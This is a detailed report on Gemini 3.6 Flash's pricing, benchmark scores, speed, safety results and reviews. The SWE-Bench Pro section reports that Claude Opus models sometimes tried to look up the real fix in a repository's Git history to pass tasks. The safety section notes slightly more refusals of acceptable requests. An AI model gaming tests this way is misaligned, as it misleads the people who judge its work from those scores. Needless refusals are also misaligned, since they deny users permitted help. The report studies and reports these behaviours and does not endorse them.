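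Lowering the thinking level can help with simple tasks, as the earlier measurements showed, but it can raise the cost per solved task if more attempts fail. Suppose an attempt at medium costs 10 cents and succeeds 80% of the time, so each solved task costs 12.5 cents on average. If the low setting cuts the cost per attempt to 7 cents but the success rate to 50%, each solved task costs 14 cents.

Some requests can go to a smaller model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which costs $0.30 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens. Artificial Analysis measured it at $0.09 per task on the index. It scored 14 points lower than 3.6 Flash, so it is a candidate for routine work such as sorting and extraction, with harder requests going to 3.6 Flash.

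Large Google Cloud customers may also get a discount by committing to a certain level of spending. Customers who don't need to keep processing in a particular region can avoid the 10% surcharge by using the global endpoint.

### Budgeting for January

On 1 January 2027, every token and storage rate doubles, while the search fee stays the same. For an unchanged workload, the January bill is twice what was spent on tokens and storage in December, plus the same amount for search.

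A team that ran the date bug job 10,000 times a month, with full caching and two searches per run, would make 20,000 search queries. The first 5,000 are free, so it would pay for 15,000.

| Monthly cost | December 2026 | January 2027 | January, all runs on flex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | $205 | $410 | $205 |
| Search | $210 | $210 | $210 |
| Total | $415 | $620 | $415 |

The total rises by 49% rather than doubling because half of the December bill was for search. Moving every run to flex would cancel the increase, and moving half of them would bring the bill to about $517. A team that already uses flex and caching for everything has fewer easy savings left and can expect its token spending to double.

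Averages from a small trial are unreliable for budgeting. One call in the launch-day tests used 62,916 thinking tokens, which would cost about 47 cents at list price, as much as eleven normal runs. It makes sense to set a spending alert and leave a margin based on the team's most expensive runs. For enterprise customers who receive the discount as credits, the charge before credits is probably the best guide to what they will pay in January.

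Switching to 3.8 Flash won't avoid the increase, because Google has put it on the same schedule. *Introducing Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presents the newer Hydrogen as a fast, cost-efficient model for agents and everyday tasks. It already costs $1.50 per million input tokens and $7.50 per million output tokens, which is twice 3.6 Flash's price in December and the same as its price in January, except for caching. Google Cloud charges $0.075 per million tokens to read Hydrogen's cached input, half of 3.6 Flash's list rate, but from 12 January it will also charge $1.875 per million tokens to write to the cache.

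TinyFish warned that promotional prices influence what people build, and that people are committed to those designs by the time the promotion ends. An agent that checks its work three times may look affordable at the introductory price but wasteful at the list price. Teams designing something now should calculate its cost at the list prices of $1.50 and $7.50, and treat any savings before January as a bonus.

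## Judging its coding ability

Gemini 3.6 Flash is better at coding than Gemini 3.5 Flash, with large gains on long programming jobs and machine learning work but small gains on most other coding tests. In July 2026 it still trailed three rivals on three of the four tests below. The scores come from the model card Google DeepMind published at launch.

| Test | Gemini 3.6 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.6 Luna | Grok 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
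|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 49% | 37% | 67% | 54% | 54% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (public set) | 58.7% | 55.1% | 62.7% | 64.7% | 63.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 78.0% | 76.2% | 84.7% | 83.3% | 80.4% |
| MLE-Bench | 63.9% | 49.7% | 47.6% | 43.2% | 66.9% |

### DeepSWE

In DeepSWE, an agent has to make a substantial change to a real open-source project. Examples in theanonymousone's copy of the leaderboard include adding functions to the etree library for comparing, patching and merging XML files, and making Cliffy, a toolkit for command-line programs, read its settings from configuration files. According to *The DeepSWE Scenario Catalog*, the median task has 273 words of instructions and 38 hidden tests, and its reference solution adds 612 lines of code.

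In Datacurve's *DeepSWE*, the agent works in an isolated container without internet access and commits its changes when it finishes. The grading software applies those changes to a clean copy of the project and runs hidden tests. These check what the program does, so a solution can pass even if its design differs from the reference solution. The score is the share of attempts that pass, and Epoch AI notes that running out of time or exceeding the model's context limit counts as a failure. Datacurve had every task written from scratch, so a model is unlikely to have seen the answers in training.

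Google took both models' scores from Datacurve's public leaderboard, according to Agentpedia (2026), a site with guides for developers. 3.5 Flash scored 37%, or about 42 of the 113 tasks per run, and 3.6 Flash scored 49%, or about 55 tasks. Datacurve put the older model's margin of error at ±2 percentage points, so luck is unlikely to explain the 12-point gap.

3.6 Flash ran at a high thinking level and 3.5 Flash at medium, which may explain part of 3.6 Flash's lead, since this setting can change DeepSWE scores a lot. LLM Reference's *DeepSWE 1.1* (2026) lists an Anthropic model at 57.7% on its low setting and 68.8% on its maximum. But 3.6 Flash wrote only about a third as many tokens as 3.5 Flash, so it didn't win by reasoning for longer. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the two at the same level.

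The hidden tests also miss some mistakes. *Veritas* (2026), a study of how benchmarks grade agents, took DeepSWE's reference solutions and removed one piece at a time. On 36 of the 106 tasks it could check, at least one incomplete solution still received full marks. The study still rated DeepSWE's graders the strongest of the official ones it examined. It did not measure how often models pass with incomplete work, but some of the solutions counted in the 49% may be ones a careful reviewer would reject. The gap between the two Gemini models is probably more reliable than either score, since the same tests graded both.

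One of Datacurve's founding engineers acknowledged in a conference talk, *DeepSWE* (Shi, 2026), that the test also has too little bug localization (finding which part of the code causes a fault) and refactoring (reorganizing code without changing what it does). The 12-point gain is therefore weaker evidence for a team that mostly does those things.

### SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench

SWE-Bench Pro draws its tasks from changes that developers made to real projects. The agent receives a description of what to do and the project as it was before the change, and it succeeds if its code passes the tests. The full benchmark has 1,865 problems from 41 projects, according to the paper *SWE-Bench Pro*, but Google reports results only for the public set, which covers 11 of those projects.

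Google ran this test itself. Google's *Model Evaluation* (2026), the methodology for 3.5 Flash, describes averaging five runs in an internal version of the company's Antigravity harness. If Google used the same setup for 3.6 Flash, customers can't reproduce the 58.7% exactly, because they don't have that harness.

The gain of 3.6 points is modest, and the benchmark has known problems. Datacurve audited the benchmark's graders and reported 8% false positives (bad solutions that passed) and 25% false negatives (good solutions that failed). Datacurve makes a competing benchmark, and its later technical report describes these figures more cautiously, as disagreements between the graders and a judge. But the weakness is plausible, since a test may reject a correct solution because it lacks a helper function with the name the original developer chose.

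Access to a project's later history may also affect the comparison with rivals. When a benchmark leaves that history in place, an agent can look up the real fix with Git, the software that records changes to code. Shi reported that Claude Opus 4.6 tried this in 25% of the runs his team examined and Claude Opus 4.7 in 18%, while Gemini models averaged about 1%. He didn't report how often it worked or give a figure for Claude Sonnet 5. Still, Sonnet's 4.5-point lead over 3.6 Flash on SWE-Bench Pro is less convincing than it would be on a test that removes the history, as DeepSWE v1.1 does.

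Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands, such as compiling a program from source or setting up a server. Tests then check whether the system is in the right state. Google ran its own models in Terminus 2, the benchmark's standard harness, and 3.6 Flash scored 1.8 points higher than 3.5 Flash, a difference of fewer than two tasks.

Vals AI (2026) ran Terminal-Bench three times on 3.6 Flash at high thinking and got 73.78%, about four points below Google's 78.0% on the same benchmark. That difference is more than twice the gain that Google reported over the previous model. Terminal-Bench therefore gives little reason to think that 3.6 Flash is better than the previous model at command-line work.

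Vals AI also found small improvements on subsets of two other coding tests. 3.6 Flash scored 77.45% on SWE-bench Verified, about two points more than 3.5 Flash. On Vibe Code Bench, in which a model builds a web application from a written description, it scored 57.88%, about three points more. Any one gain could be noise, but 3.6 Flash also scored higher on SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench, so it is probably slightly better at ordinary coding.

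In Vals AI's launch tests, the model did best on security repairs. It ranked first, with 84.75%, on the part of CyberBench that measures fixing real vulnerabilities in open-source software.

3.6 Flash's larger gain on DeepSWE than on SWE-Bench Pro makes sense, because DeepSWE tasks require more code and so give an agent many more chances to go wrong. Datacurve gives the average reference solution as 668 lines for DeepSWE and 120 for SWE-Bench Pro. A model that gets stuck less often should gain most on long tasks, which is also where 3.6 Flash saves the most tokens.

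### MLE-Bench

MLE-Bench tests how well AI agents do machine learning engineering. OpenAI built it from past competitions on Kaggle, a website where people compete to make the most accurate predictions from a dataset. In a typical task, the agent receives labeled examples, trains a model on them and submits predictions for new examples.

The gain here was 14.2 points, the largest of the four. According to Agentpedia's summary of Google's methodology, Google used a partial version with 30 problems and ran each one twice. The agent had an Nvidia H100 graphics processor, internet access and up to 256 tool calls. Google reported an "Average Position Score", which presumably reflects where the agent's predictions would have placed in each competition. A score of 63.9% therefore doesn't mean that the model solved that share of the problems.

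This is the least certain of the large gains. Google ran the test itself on a small number of problems. Kaggle competitors often publish their methods, so a model with internet access may score well by finding a good solution as well as by inventing one. Finding solutions is useful in practice, but it will help less with a company's private data. The result is most relevant to teams that want an agent to run experiments and train predictive models. The other tests are more relevant to teams that build websites or maintain business software.

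### Rivals in July and later

Google's launch post compares the new models only with previous versions of Gemini and doesn't compare their cost with competitors'. Sébastien complained about both, and called the missing cost comparison the most conspicuous thing in the announcement. However, the model card and Google DeepMind's product page both compare 3.6 Flash with Luna, Grok and Sonnet and list their prices. Both still leave out some of the models Sébastien wanted to see, such as Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3.

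Gemini 3.6 Flash came last of the four models on DeepSWE, SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench, which is probably why the launch post left the comparison out. Luna, which had a lower list price, scored 18 points higher on DeepSWE and between 4 and 7 points higher on the other two. Grok and Sonnet scored 5 points higher than 3.6 Flash on DeepSWE.

MLE-Bench is the exception: 3.6 Flash beat Luna by 16 points and Grok by 21, and came within 3 points of Sonnet, which cost twice as much per token at full price. Other companies are unlikely to have published results for Google's set of 30 problems, so Google probably tested the rival models itself, and it may have known better how to get good results from its own.

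Comparisons between models from different companies are less reliable than comparisons between two Gemini models. Agentpedia points out that the rivals' scores in the card were often reported by their own makers, who may have used different harnesses and settings. DeepSWE is probably the fairest of the four tests because Datacurve runs every model on its leaderboard in the same harness. Luna's lead is also largest on DeepSWE.

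Three weeks later, Google DeepMind published more results for 3.6 Flash in the card for Gemini 3.7 Flash. This time the rivals included Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 and GPT-5.6 Terra, which is more expensive than Luna. A dash means the card gives no result.

| Test | Gemini 3.6 Flash | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 | Muse Spark 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 1.1 | 34.4% | 41.3% | 42.7% | — |
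| Code Arena | 1538 | 1523 | 1541 | 1535 |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | 5.4% | 20.8% | 14.6% | — |

FrontierCode measures the quality of production code, meaning code good enough for a company to use. 3.6 Flash scored about 7 points below Terra and 8 below Sonnet. The card doesn't include a FrontierCode score for 3.5 Flash, so these results can't show whether 3.6 Flash improved on it.

Code Arena is a web development test in which people compare two models' work and vote for the better one. The votes produce an Elo rating, as in chess. All four models had similar ratings, and 3.6 Flash's 15-point lead over Terra means it would win about 52% of their matchups. This is its best result against more expensive rivals, and a team that mostly builds web pages could reasonably give Code Arena more weight than DeepSWE.

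On Terminal-Bench 3.0, which Google describes as a test of general agent capabilities, Gemini 3.6 Flash scored only 5.4%, and Terra scored nearly four times as high. Gemini 3.6 Flash's 78.0% on the earlier version shows that it can do many well-defined command-line jobs, but it failed almost all of the harder ones.

By November, the highest DeepSWE score listed by LLM Reference was 79.0%, from Meta's Muse Wonder, and the model in 25th place had 56.6%. Gemini 3.6 Flash's 49% would rank below 25th place.

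### How it behaves when it codes

Google reports that 3.6 Flash makes fewer unwanted edits, including fewer changes to files when a developer has asked only for a diagnosis. If someone asks why a page loads slowly, for example, the agent should explain the cause without changing the code.

Google doesn't publish a count of unwanted edits. Its launch post cites the DeepSWE scores as evidence, but those scores don't measure unwanted edits directly. An agent could rewrite unrelated files and still pass, as long as it broke nothing the hidden tests cover. A higher pass rate is consistent with more careful editing, but a team that cares about unwanted edits would need to count them itself.

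The model tends to run diagnostic scripts before editing code, which can prevent wrong edits. If an online shop sometimes charges the wrong total, for example, the model might write a short script that runs sample orders through the price calculation and prints each step. If the output shows that the shop applies a discount twice, the model can fix that code. Without the script, it might have treated the bug as a rounding error and edited the wrong function.

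The same habit is wasteful when the answer is obvious. Changing a button's color rarely needs investigation, and naming the file and the exact change in the request may help the model skip it.

Google found that 3.6 Flash was better at making code that works, but that human evaluators preferred the layout and styling of earlier models. The Code Arena result doesn't contradict this, because the August card doesn't compare 3.6 Flash with earlier Gemini models there. Google recommends giving the model explicit design guidelines. For example, instead of just asking for a settings page, a developer could specify the fonts, spacing and colors, or tell the agent to reuse the components from an existing page.

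### Testing it on one's own repository

A team's closed issues make good test tasks because the team already knows the right answers. Agentpedia suggests using 20 of them with hidden tests. For each issue, a developer restores the project to the point just before the fix and gives the agent the original description. The developer holds back the tests that came with the fix and deletes the later Git history so the agent can't look up the answer. After each attempt, the developer applies the agent's changes to a clean copy and runs the hidden tests, along with the old ones to check whether the agent has broken something that used to work.

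The issues should resemble the team's normal work, including the bug hunts and refactoring that DeepSWE mostly leaves out. The harness should be the one the developers will use. Shi reported that models did about as well in DeepSWE's simple harness as in their makers' own harnesses, but the evidence came from a pilot on ten tasks.

The hidden tests are also worth checking with the method from *Veritas*. The developer removes one meaningful piece of the real fix and reruns the tests. If they still pass, they are too weak to grade that task and need improving first.

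Code can pass every test and still be hard to maintain. A reviewer who doesn't know which model wrote each change should decide whether to accept it, count the changed lines unrelated to the task and note what needs correcting. Agentpedia recommends setting the standard before looking at results. Its example standard requires no drop in the share of hidden tests passed, fewer unrelated lines and a cost per accepted task at least 15% lower.

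Twenty tasks are enough to reveal a serious weakness but not to rank two similar models. A gap as large as the one on DeepSWE would be a difference of only two or three tasks. The team will often learn more from reading the failed attempts than from the totals.

| Failure to watch for | How to spot it | What may help |
|---|---|---|
| The agent leaves out part of the request | Check each requirement separately | Number the requirements |
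| It writes no tests of its own | Look for new tests in the change | Ask it to write and run them |
| It edits unrelated code | Count changed lines outside the task | Name the files it may change |
| It keeps retrying a failed fix | Look for the same error several times in the log | Limit the number of turns |
| It investigates a trivial change | Count tool calls before the first edit | Name the file and the exact change |
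| Its pages work but look poor | Open them in a browser | Supply design guidelines |
| It uses an outdated version of a library | Look for build errors and warnings | Supply current documentation |

The first two failures make each other worse. Shi's team found that Claude models omitted part of a multipart request in about two thirds of the attempts it examined, for instance by supporting one way of calling a function but not the other. The team gave no such figure for 3.6 Flash, but reported that Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote their own tests much less often than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 did. If 3.6 Flash also writes few tests, it will have fewer chances to catch an omission before it hands over the work. Asking for at least one test per requirement takes little effort, although someone still has to check that the tests cover the whole request.

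## Judging its speed, general ability and work as an agent

Gemini 3.6 Flash finishes work about twice as fast as Gemini 3.5 Flash but isn't much more capable overall. Artificial Analysis scored both models at 50 on its Intelligence Index in July 2026. Outside coding, 3.6 Flash does best at reading charts, finding passages in long documents and doing short tasks on a computer desktop. It does much worse at long tasks with many requirements, where one omission can spoil the result.

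### Why the overall score didn't move

A gain on one test raises the index only in proportion to that test's weight. Gemini 3.6 Flash gained 72 points on GDPval-AA v2, a test of office work, and lost 3 points on Humanity's Last Exam.

GDPval-AA produces a rating, which Artificial Analysis converts to a percentage by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*. A 72-point gain in the rating therefore equals 3.6 percentage points and, at a weight of 20%, adds only 0.7 points to the index.

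The table shows the estimated effect of each change for five of the nine tests. It uses the weights that Artificial Analysis set in June. Some of the 3.6 Flash scores come from LLMBase, a site that republishes the firm's results.

| Test | Weight | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.6 Flash | Effect on the index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA v2 (office work) | 20% | 1349 | 1421 | +0.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (hard academic questions) | 12% | 41% | 38% | −0.4 |
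| SciCode (scientific programming) | 8% | 53.1% | 52.7% | 0.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 6% | 92.2% | 92.8% | 0.0 |
| AA-LCR (reasoning over long documents) | 6% | 69.3% | 69.7% | 0.0 |

These changes add up to about 0.4 points, which can disappear when Artificial Analysis rounds to a whole number. The firm reported similar scores for the two models on the rest of the index.

Most of the large gains Google advertised were on tests outside the index, including DeepSWE, MLE-Bench and the computer-use test OSWorld-Verified. The flat score is consistent with those gains but suggests they are specific to certain kinds of work. Vals AI's composite score also suggests this. It put 3.6 Flash 13th of 43 models at 55.35%, within 2.28 points of 3.5 Flash, which apparently scored higher.

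Several rivals scored higher than Gemini 3.6 Flash on the same version of the index. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) listed GPT-5.6 Luna at 51, Grok 4.5 at 54 and GPT-5.6 Terra at 55. Luna's one-point lead is too small to matter much in practice.

### Why the scores 55, 50 and 52 all appear

Each of these scores belongs to a different version of the index. A dash means that no score is given here for that version.

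| Index version | In use | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.6 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | January to June 2026 | 55 | — |
| 4.1 | June to August 2026 | 50 | 50 |
| 4.1.1 | August to September 2026 | — | 52 |

Only the middle row compares the two models fairly.

The June revision changed some scales as well as the tests. Artificial Analysis's GDPval-AA rating for 3.5 Flash fell from 1656 in May to 1349 by July because the firm had reset the scale so that human experts' work scored 1000.

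The rise from 50 to 52 came from the August revision of the index. According to Artificial Analysis, the old grader for one test, τ³-Banking, had wrongly marked some runs in which the agent hit a problem and recovered. Most models' scores moved by less than a point, and the firm didn't explain why 3.6 Flash gained more.

Later versions of the index are much harder. Artificial Analysis' *Google has released Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) reported a score of 59 for that model at the high thinking level in September. The firm's *Análise de inteligência, desempenho e preço do Gemini 3.8 Flash (Medium)* lists a score of 30 at the medium level on the current index. The thinking level probably accounts for only a few points of that drop, since Gemini 3.7 Flash scored three points lower at medium than at high in August.

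### Speed

Artificial Analysis measured 3.6 Flash at 304 output tokens per second before launch. The model averaged 1.3 minutes per task on the index, down from 2.7 minutes for 3.5 Flash.

Time per task here is the time the model spends generating output, calculated as output tokens divided by output speed. At 304 tokens per second, 3.6 Flash takes about 76 seconds to generate 23,000 tokens, which matches the published 1.3 minutes. Dividing 3.5 Flash's 28,000 tokens by its 2.7 minutes gives a speed of about 173 tokens per second.

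| Change from 3.5 Flash | Time per task |
|---|---|
| None (28,000 tokens at 173 per second) | 2.7 minutes |
| Fewer tokens only (23,000 at 173 per second) | 2.2 minutes |
| Faster output only (28,000 at 304 per second) | 1.5 minutes |
| Both (23,000 at 304 per second) | 1.3 minutes |

Most of the improvement came from faster output, which is less dependable than the saving from using fewer tokens because it depends on Google's servers and how busy they are, as well as on the model. Artificial Analysis measured 3.5 Flash at over 280 tokens per second when it launched, and *Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed* soon listed it at 204. If 3.6 Flash slowed to 173 tokens per second, it would take about 2.2 minutes per task, and the only remaining improvement would come from using fewer tokens.

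Even so, in July 3.6 Flash was quick for its level of ability. On the same version of the index, Gemini 3.1 Pro took 1.6 minutes per task and scored 46. GPT-5.5 took 3.7 minutes and scored 55, and Claude Opus 4.8 took 6.4 minutes and scored 56.

Text generation takes up only part of an agent's running time. Suppose a coding agent spends 2.7 minutes generating output and 5 minutes running tests. Cutting generation time to 1.3 minutes shortens the whole run by 18%, from 7.7 minutes to 6.3. Vals AI lists a latency of 22 minutes 8 seconds for 3.6 Flash on its index, which includes long coding jobs.

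The speed is most valuable when a person is waiting for each reply, as in customer support or live coding. It matters little for overnight work. A customer who uses flex to save money may wait longer for a request to start than for the model to answer it.

### Results outside coding

Google DeepMind published these results at launch. A dash means the model card gives no score.

| Test | Gemini 3.6 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.6 Luna | Grok 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
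|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified (operating a computer) | 83.0% | 78.4% | 72.6% | — | 81.2% |
| GDPval-AA v2 (office work) | 1421 | 1349 | 1584 | 1535 | 1607 |
| CharXiv, no tools (charts) | 85.2% | 84.2% | 82.7% | 81.6% | 77.0% |
| CharXiv, with tools | 89.4% | 84.9% | — | — | 88.3% |
| GDM-MRCR v2, up to 128K tokens (long documents) | 91.8% | 77.3% | 74.8% | 81.4% | 71.6% |
| GDM-MRCR v2, at 1M tokens | 54.0% | 26.6% | — | — | — |

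The August model card for Gemini 3.7 Flash, also from Google DeepMind, adds three harder tests.

| Test | Gemini 3.6 Flash | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 | Muse Spark 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-2.0 (long computer jobs) | 33.8% | 50.2% | — | — |
| AutomationBench (business workflows) | 17.0% | 23.6% | 10.7% | — |
| GDP.pdf (professional documents) | 22.0% | 24.7% | 28.0% | 16.0% |

### Operating a computer

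In OSWorld-Verified, an agent does tasks on a real desktop, such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a program's settings, by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. Google averaged five runs and allowed up to 100 steps per task when it tested 3.5 Flash, and it probably tested 3.6 Flash the same way.

The model's 83.0% is above the 72.4% human baseline that Walker gives for OSWorld in *OSWorld 2026*, but this doesn't establish that it is better than people at using a computer. The *OSWorld* project has repaired faulty tasks since it introduced the benchmark, so the two figures may not come from identical tests. Epoch AI also points out that most people use Windows and Microsoft Office, while the benchmark uses other software, and that agents can do much of the benchmark with terminal commands and Python scripts.

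An 83% success rate is also less reassuring when an agent must complete several tasks in a row. If each of five tasks had an independent 83% chance of success, the agent would complete all five only 39% of the time.

OSWorld 2.0 tests longer jobs. According to Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0*, its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, and the grading software checks an average of about 27 points per task. The benchmark's strict score counts only tasks that pass every check, while its partial score averages the share of checks passed.

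Google DeepMind doesn't specify whether its 33.8% is a strict or a partial score. Epoch AI notes that strict scores are low even for the best models, so the 33.8% is more likely to be partial. In that case, 3.6 Flash passed about a third of the checks on average and may have finished far fewer than a third of the tasks.

The model is reasonable to try on short, repetitive screen work where mistakes are easy to undo, such as copying records between two programs. It is a poor choice for an unsupervised job that would take a person an hour or more. Google's developer page still labels computer use a preview feature. If a program has an API, calling it directly is usually more reliable than having a model click through its screens.

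### Office work and business workflows

GDPval-AA has 220 tasks based on work in 44 occupations. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the model can search the web, run code and view images to produce finished files such as reports or spreadsheets. An AI judge compares two models' files without knowing which model made them, and Artificial Analysis uses the results to calculate an Elo rating.

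On the usual Elo scale, a 72-point lead means the judges would prefer 3.6 Flash's work to 3.5 Flash's about 60% of the time. They would prefer it to Grok's only 34% of the time, to Luna's 28% and to Sonnet's 26%. This is 3.6 Flash's weakest result in the launch table, and Luna beats it despite having a lower list price.

A rating of 1421 is far above the human experts' 1000, but the comparison depends on AI judges, which may give too much credit for polish. A well-formatted financial report can still contain a wrong number. Companies should have someone who knows the subject check the content before they use it.

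Artificial Analysis also runs AA-Briefcase, in which agents work on business projects that span several simulated weeks and include thousands of source files. The firm rated Gemini 3.7 Flash at 1132, 169 points above its predecessor, which puts 3.6 Flash at 963. That is slightly below the 1000 the firm assigns to GPT-5.5, an older OpenAI model, at medium reasoning.

AutomationBench, made by the automation company Zapier, tests whether an agent can carry out a workflow across several business apps. For example, the agent might have to read a support ticket in Zendesk, update the customer's record in Salesforce and notify a colleague in Slack. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 17.0%, ahead of Claude Sonnet 5 but behind GPT-5.6 Terra.

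That score probably counts only fully completed tasks. Gemini 3.7 Flash got 30.4% in Google's table but 62.7% in Artificial Analysis's version of the test, which gives partial credit for tasks where the agent breaks no rules. 3.6 Flash may have nearly finished some of the tasks it failed. But leaving a workflow half-finished can do more harm than not starting it, for example if the agent tells a customer that a refund is on its way and never issues it.

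Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.7 Flash* described the newer model as better at adapting to roadblocks, asking for clarification and following instructions, so these are likely weak points of 3.6 Flash. A team that uses 3.6 Flash for workflows should specify each required step, use ordinary software to check that it happened, and require a person's approval for payments, deletions and messages to customers.

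### Charts and long documents

CharXiv tests whether a model can answer questions about complicated charts. Without tools, 3.6 Flash beat Luna, Grok and Sonnet but led 3.5 Flash by only one point. With tools, its lead over 3.5 Flash grew to 4.5 points, and it got 10.6% of answers wrong, compared with 15.1% for 3.5 Flash. Customers who need data from charts should therefore test it with tools such as code execution switched on, but important figures still need checking against the chart.

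The model also did well on long videos. It scored 84.2% on LVBench in August, compared with 78.9% for Terra and 68.5% for Sonnet.

GDM-MRCR v2 tests whether a model can find the right passage among similar ones in a very long text. In the eight-needle version, a conversation might contain eight poems on the same subject, and the model has to reproduce the third. At lengths up to 128,000 tokens, or roughly 96,000 words, 3.6 Flash scored 14.5 points higher than 3.5 Flash and beat all three rivals.

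Gemini 3.6 Flash's lead over rivals is less certain than it looks in the table. Google DeepMind listed Claude Sonnet 5 at 71.6% in July and 81.5% in August without explaining the change. The later figure cuts Gemini's lead from 20 points to 10.

At a million tokens, its score was 54.0%. That is twice the older model's score but too low for work that depends on finding every relevant clause. The drop may begin well before a million tokens. According to Google's methodology for 3.5 Flash, the 128K figure is cumulative, so it includes shorter texts, while the million-token figure measures performance only at full length. The model card has no results for lengths in between.

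Finding a passage is also easier than reasoning about it. On AA-LCR, which requires reasoning over long documents, 3.6 Flash improved by only 0.4 points. A law firm with a million tokens of contracts would do better and spend less by searching for the relevant sections first and sending the model only those.

GDP.pdf is closer to what such a firm needs. Artificial Analysis (2026) describes it as 100 PDFs totalling 4,592 pages and covering ten professional fields. Experts wrote 1,275 grading criteria, or about 13 per task, and an answer passes only if it meets every criterion for its task.

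The 22.0% score is better than it looks, because a model can fail a task after meeting most of its criteria. If the criteria were independent, a model that met 89% of them would pass about 22% of tasks with 13 criteria. The model may therefore write a useful first draft that omits an exclusion or misreads a footnote. For an insurance claim or a contract review, a person needs to check the answer against a list of everything it should cover.

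### Safety results

In Google DeepMind's automated tests, 3.6 Flash violated content policies less often than 3.5 Flash, by 1.35 percentage points in text and 5.45 points across multiple languages, with no change for images. The tone of its refusals got worse by 3.31 points, and it refused acceptable requests slightly more often. Google also added safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It described the model as substantially more resistant to jailbreaks (attempts to get around its restrictions) but didn't publish a figure. Google judged the model's dangerous capabilities largely from tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which reached none of Google's Critical Capability Levels, the thresholds at which a model could pose a severe risk without further protection. Google reasoned that 3.6 Flash had no meaningful new capabilities in those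 areas compared with 3.1 Pro. It ran additional tests only for cyberattacks, where earlier Gemini 3 models had reached an early-warning threshold, and found that 3.6 Flash was below the critical level. This is weaker evidence than testing 3.6 Flash directly in every area. However, Google later tested 3.7 Flash, a generally stronger model built on 3.6 Flash, directly in each area and found that it reached no critical level either, which supports the earlier judgment.

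## What reviewers, customers and users concluded

Most reviewers agreed that Gemini 3.6 Flash was faster and cheaper than Gemini 3.5 Flash but not much smarter. They disagreed about whether that made it a good release. Supporters thought developers running agents at scale need lower costs and shorter waits more than a higher score. Critics pointed to cheaper rivals with higher scores, and many had wanted the larger Gemini 3.5 Pro instead. Many of the verdicts came from people who don't seem to have tried the model, and the hands-on tests were small and gave mixed results.

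### The favorable case

Google argued in its launch post that teams building agents for real products need token efficiency, short delays and reliability. Making a model cheaper and faster may be worth more than making it smarter if it is already good enough for the job. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had said earlier in the year that companies were using up their annual token budgets by May (Constantin, 2026, *Google launches Gemini 3.6 Flash and a Mythos rival*, The Next Web).

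Google also quoted customers in its launch post. Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers, and Hebbia, which makes it for financial firms, found the model particularly good at reading documents, analyzing charts and data, and drafting reports. That fits the model's strong results on chart tests. But companies rarely quote disappointed customers in launch posts, and Google gave no figures from either firm, such as how many documents they tried the model on or how many errors they found.

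The software development company FullStack quotes Nick Frolov of JetBrains, which makes programming tools, as saying that 3.6 Flash codes almost as well as Gemini Pro. Nearly identical praise from JetBrains had already circulated about 3.5 Flash, so the quotation was probably about the older model.

JetBrains's choices are better evidence. It used 3.6 Flash as the default model in Junie, its coding agent, and it tests every model on a private set of tasks before offering it there. 3.6 Flash presumably did well enough on that test, but it remained the default for only a few weeks. In August, JetBrains replaced it with Gemini 3.7 Flash, which it called a clear step up.

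Some of the press also liked Google's direction. Axios' *Google releases series of new cheaper Gemini models* described competition as shifting from benchmark scores to offering the best model at the lowest price. Axios reported no tests of its own. Such a shift would give Google a reason to release a model like this, but it could also lead buyers who care most about price to choose a cheaper rival.

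The blogger Sébastien made a case against 3.6 Flash but also argued that it makes business sense for Google. Flash models run Google's own products, so a cheap, fast model that is good enough may be worth more to the company than first place on a leaderboard. That is a good reason for Google to build the model, but outside customers benefit little from Google's lower running costs unless it passes on the savings.

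### The critical case

APPSO, a Chinese technology outlet, reported that the launch had led users to mock Gemini more. One user on X complained that 3.6 Flash had the same index score as 3.5 Flash and trailed six rivals, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. Another, Angel, objected that it was less intelligent than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at medium effort and cost more to run. APPSO concluded that the price was not low enough to make up for the gap in ability.

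These critics relied on published scores and prices, which they could read without using the model. That is a reasonable way to judge value, but prices change. In *Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite, and 3.5 Flash Cyber*, a launch-day thread on the forum Hacker News, the user mchusma wrote that about ten models beat 3.6 Flash on cost and performance, but that it would be a great model at Gemini 3 Flash's price. 3.6 Flash has been fairly close to that price since August because of an introductory offer, so mchusma's objection is weaker until the price doubles in January.

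Another commenter called 3.6 Flash less intelligent and more expensive than GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model (one that customers can download and run themselves). Others replied that GLM had produced twice as much output on the Artificial Analysis index and that it couldn't take images or audio. One commenter gave GLM's output price as $4.40 per million tokens. At that price, twice as much output would cost $8.80 for every $7.50 spent on 3.6 Flash's output. On DeepSWE, though, GLM used fewer tokens than 3.6 Flash, so which model is cheaper depends on the work. Some companies also can't choose on price alone. One commenter in healthcare software said that customers there expect models from the United States, Canada or perhaps Europe.

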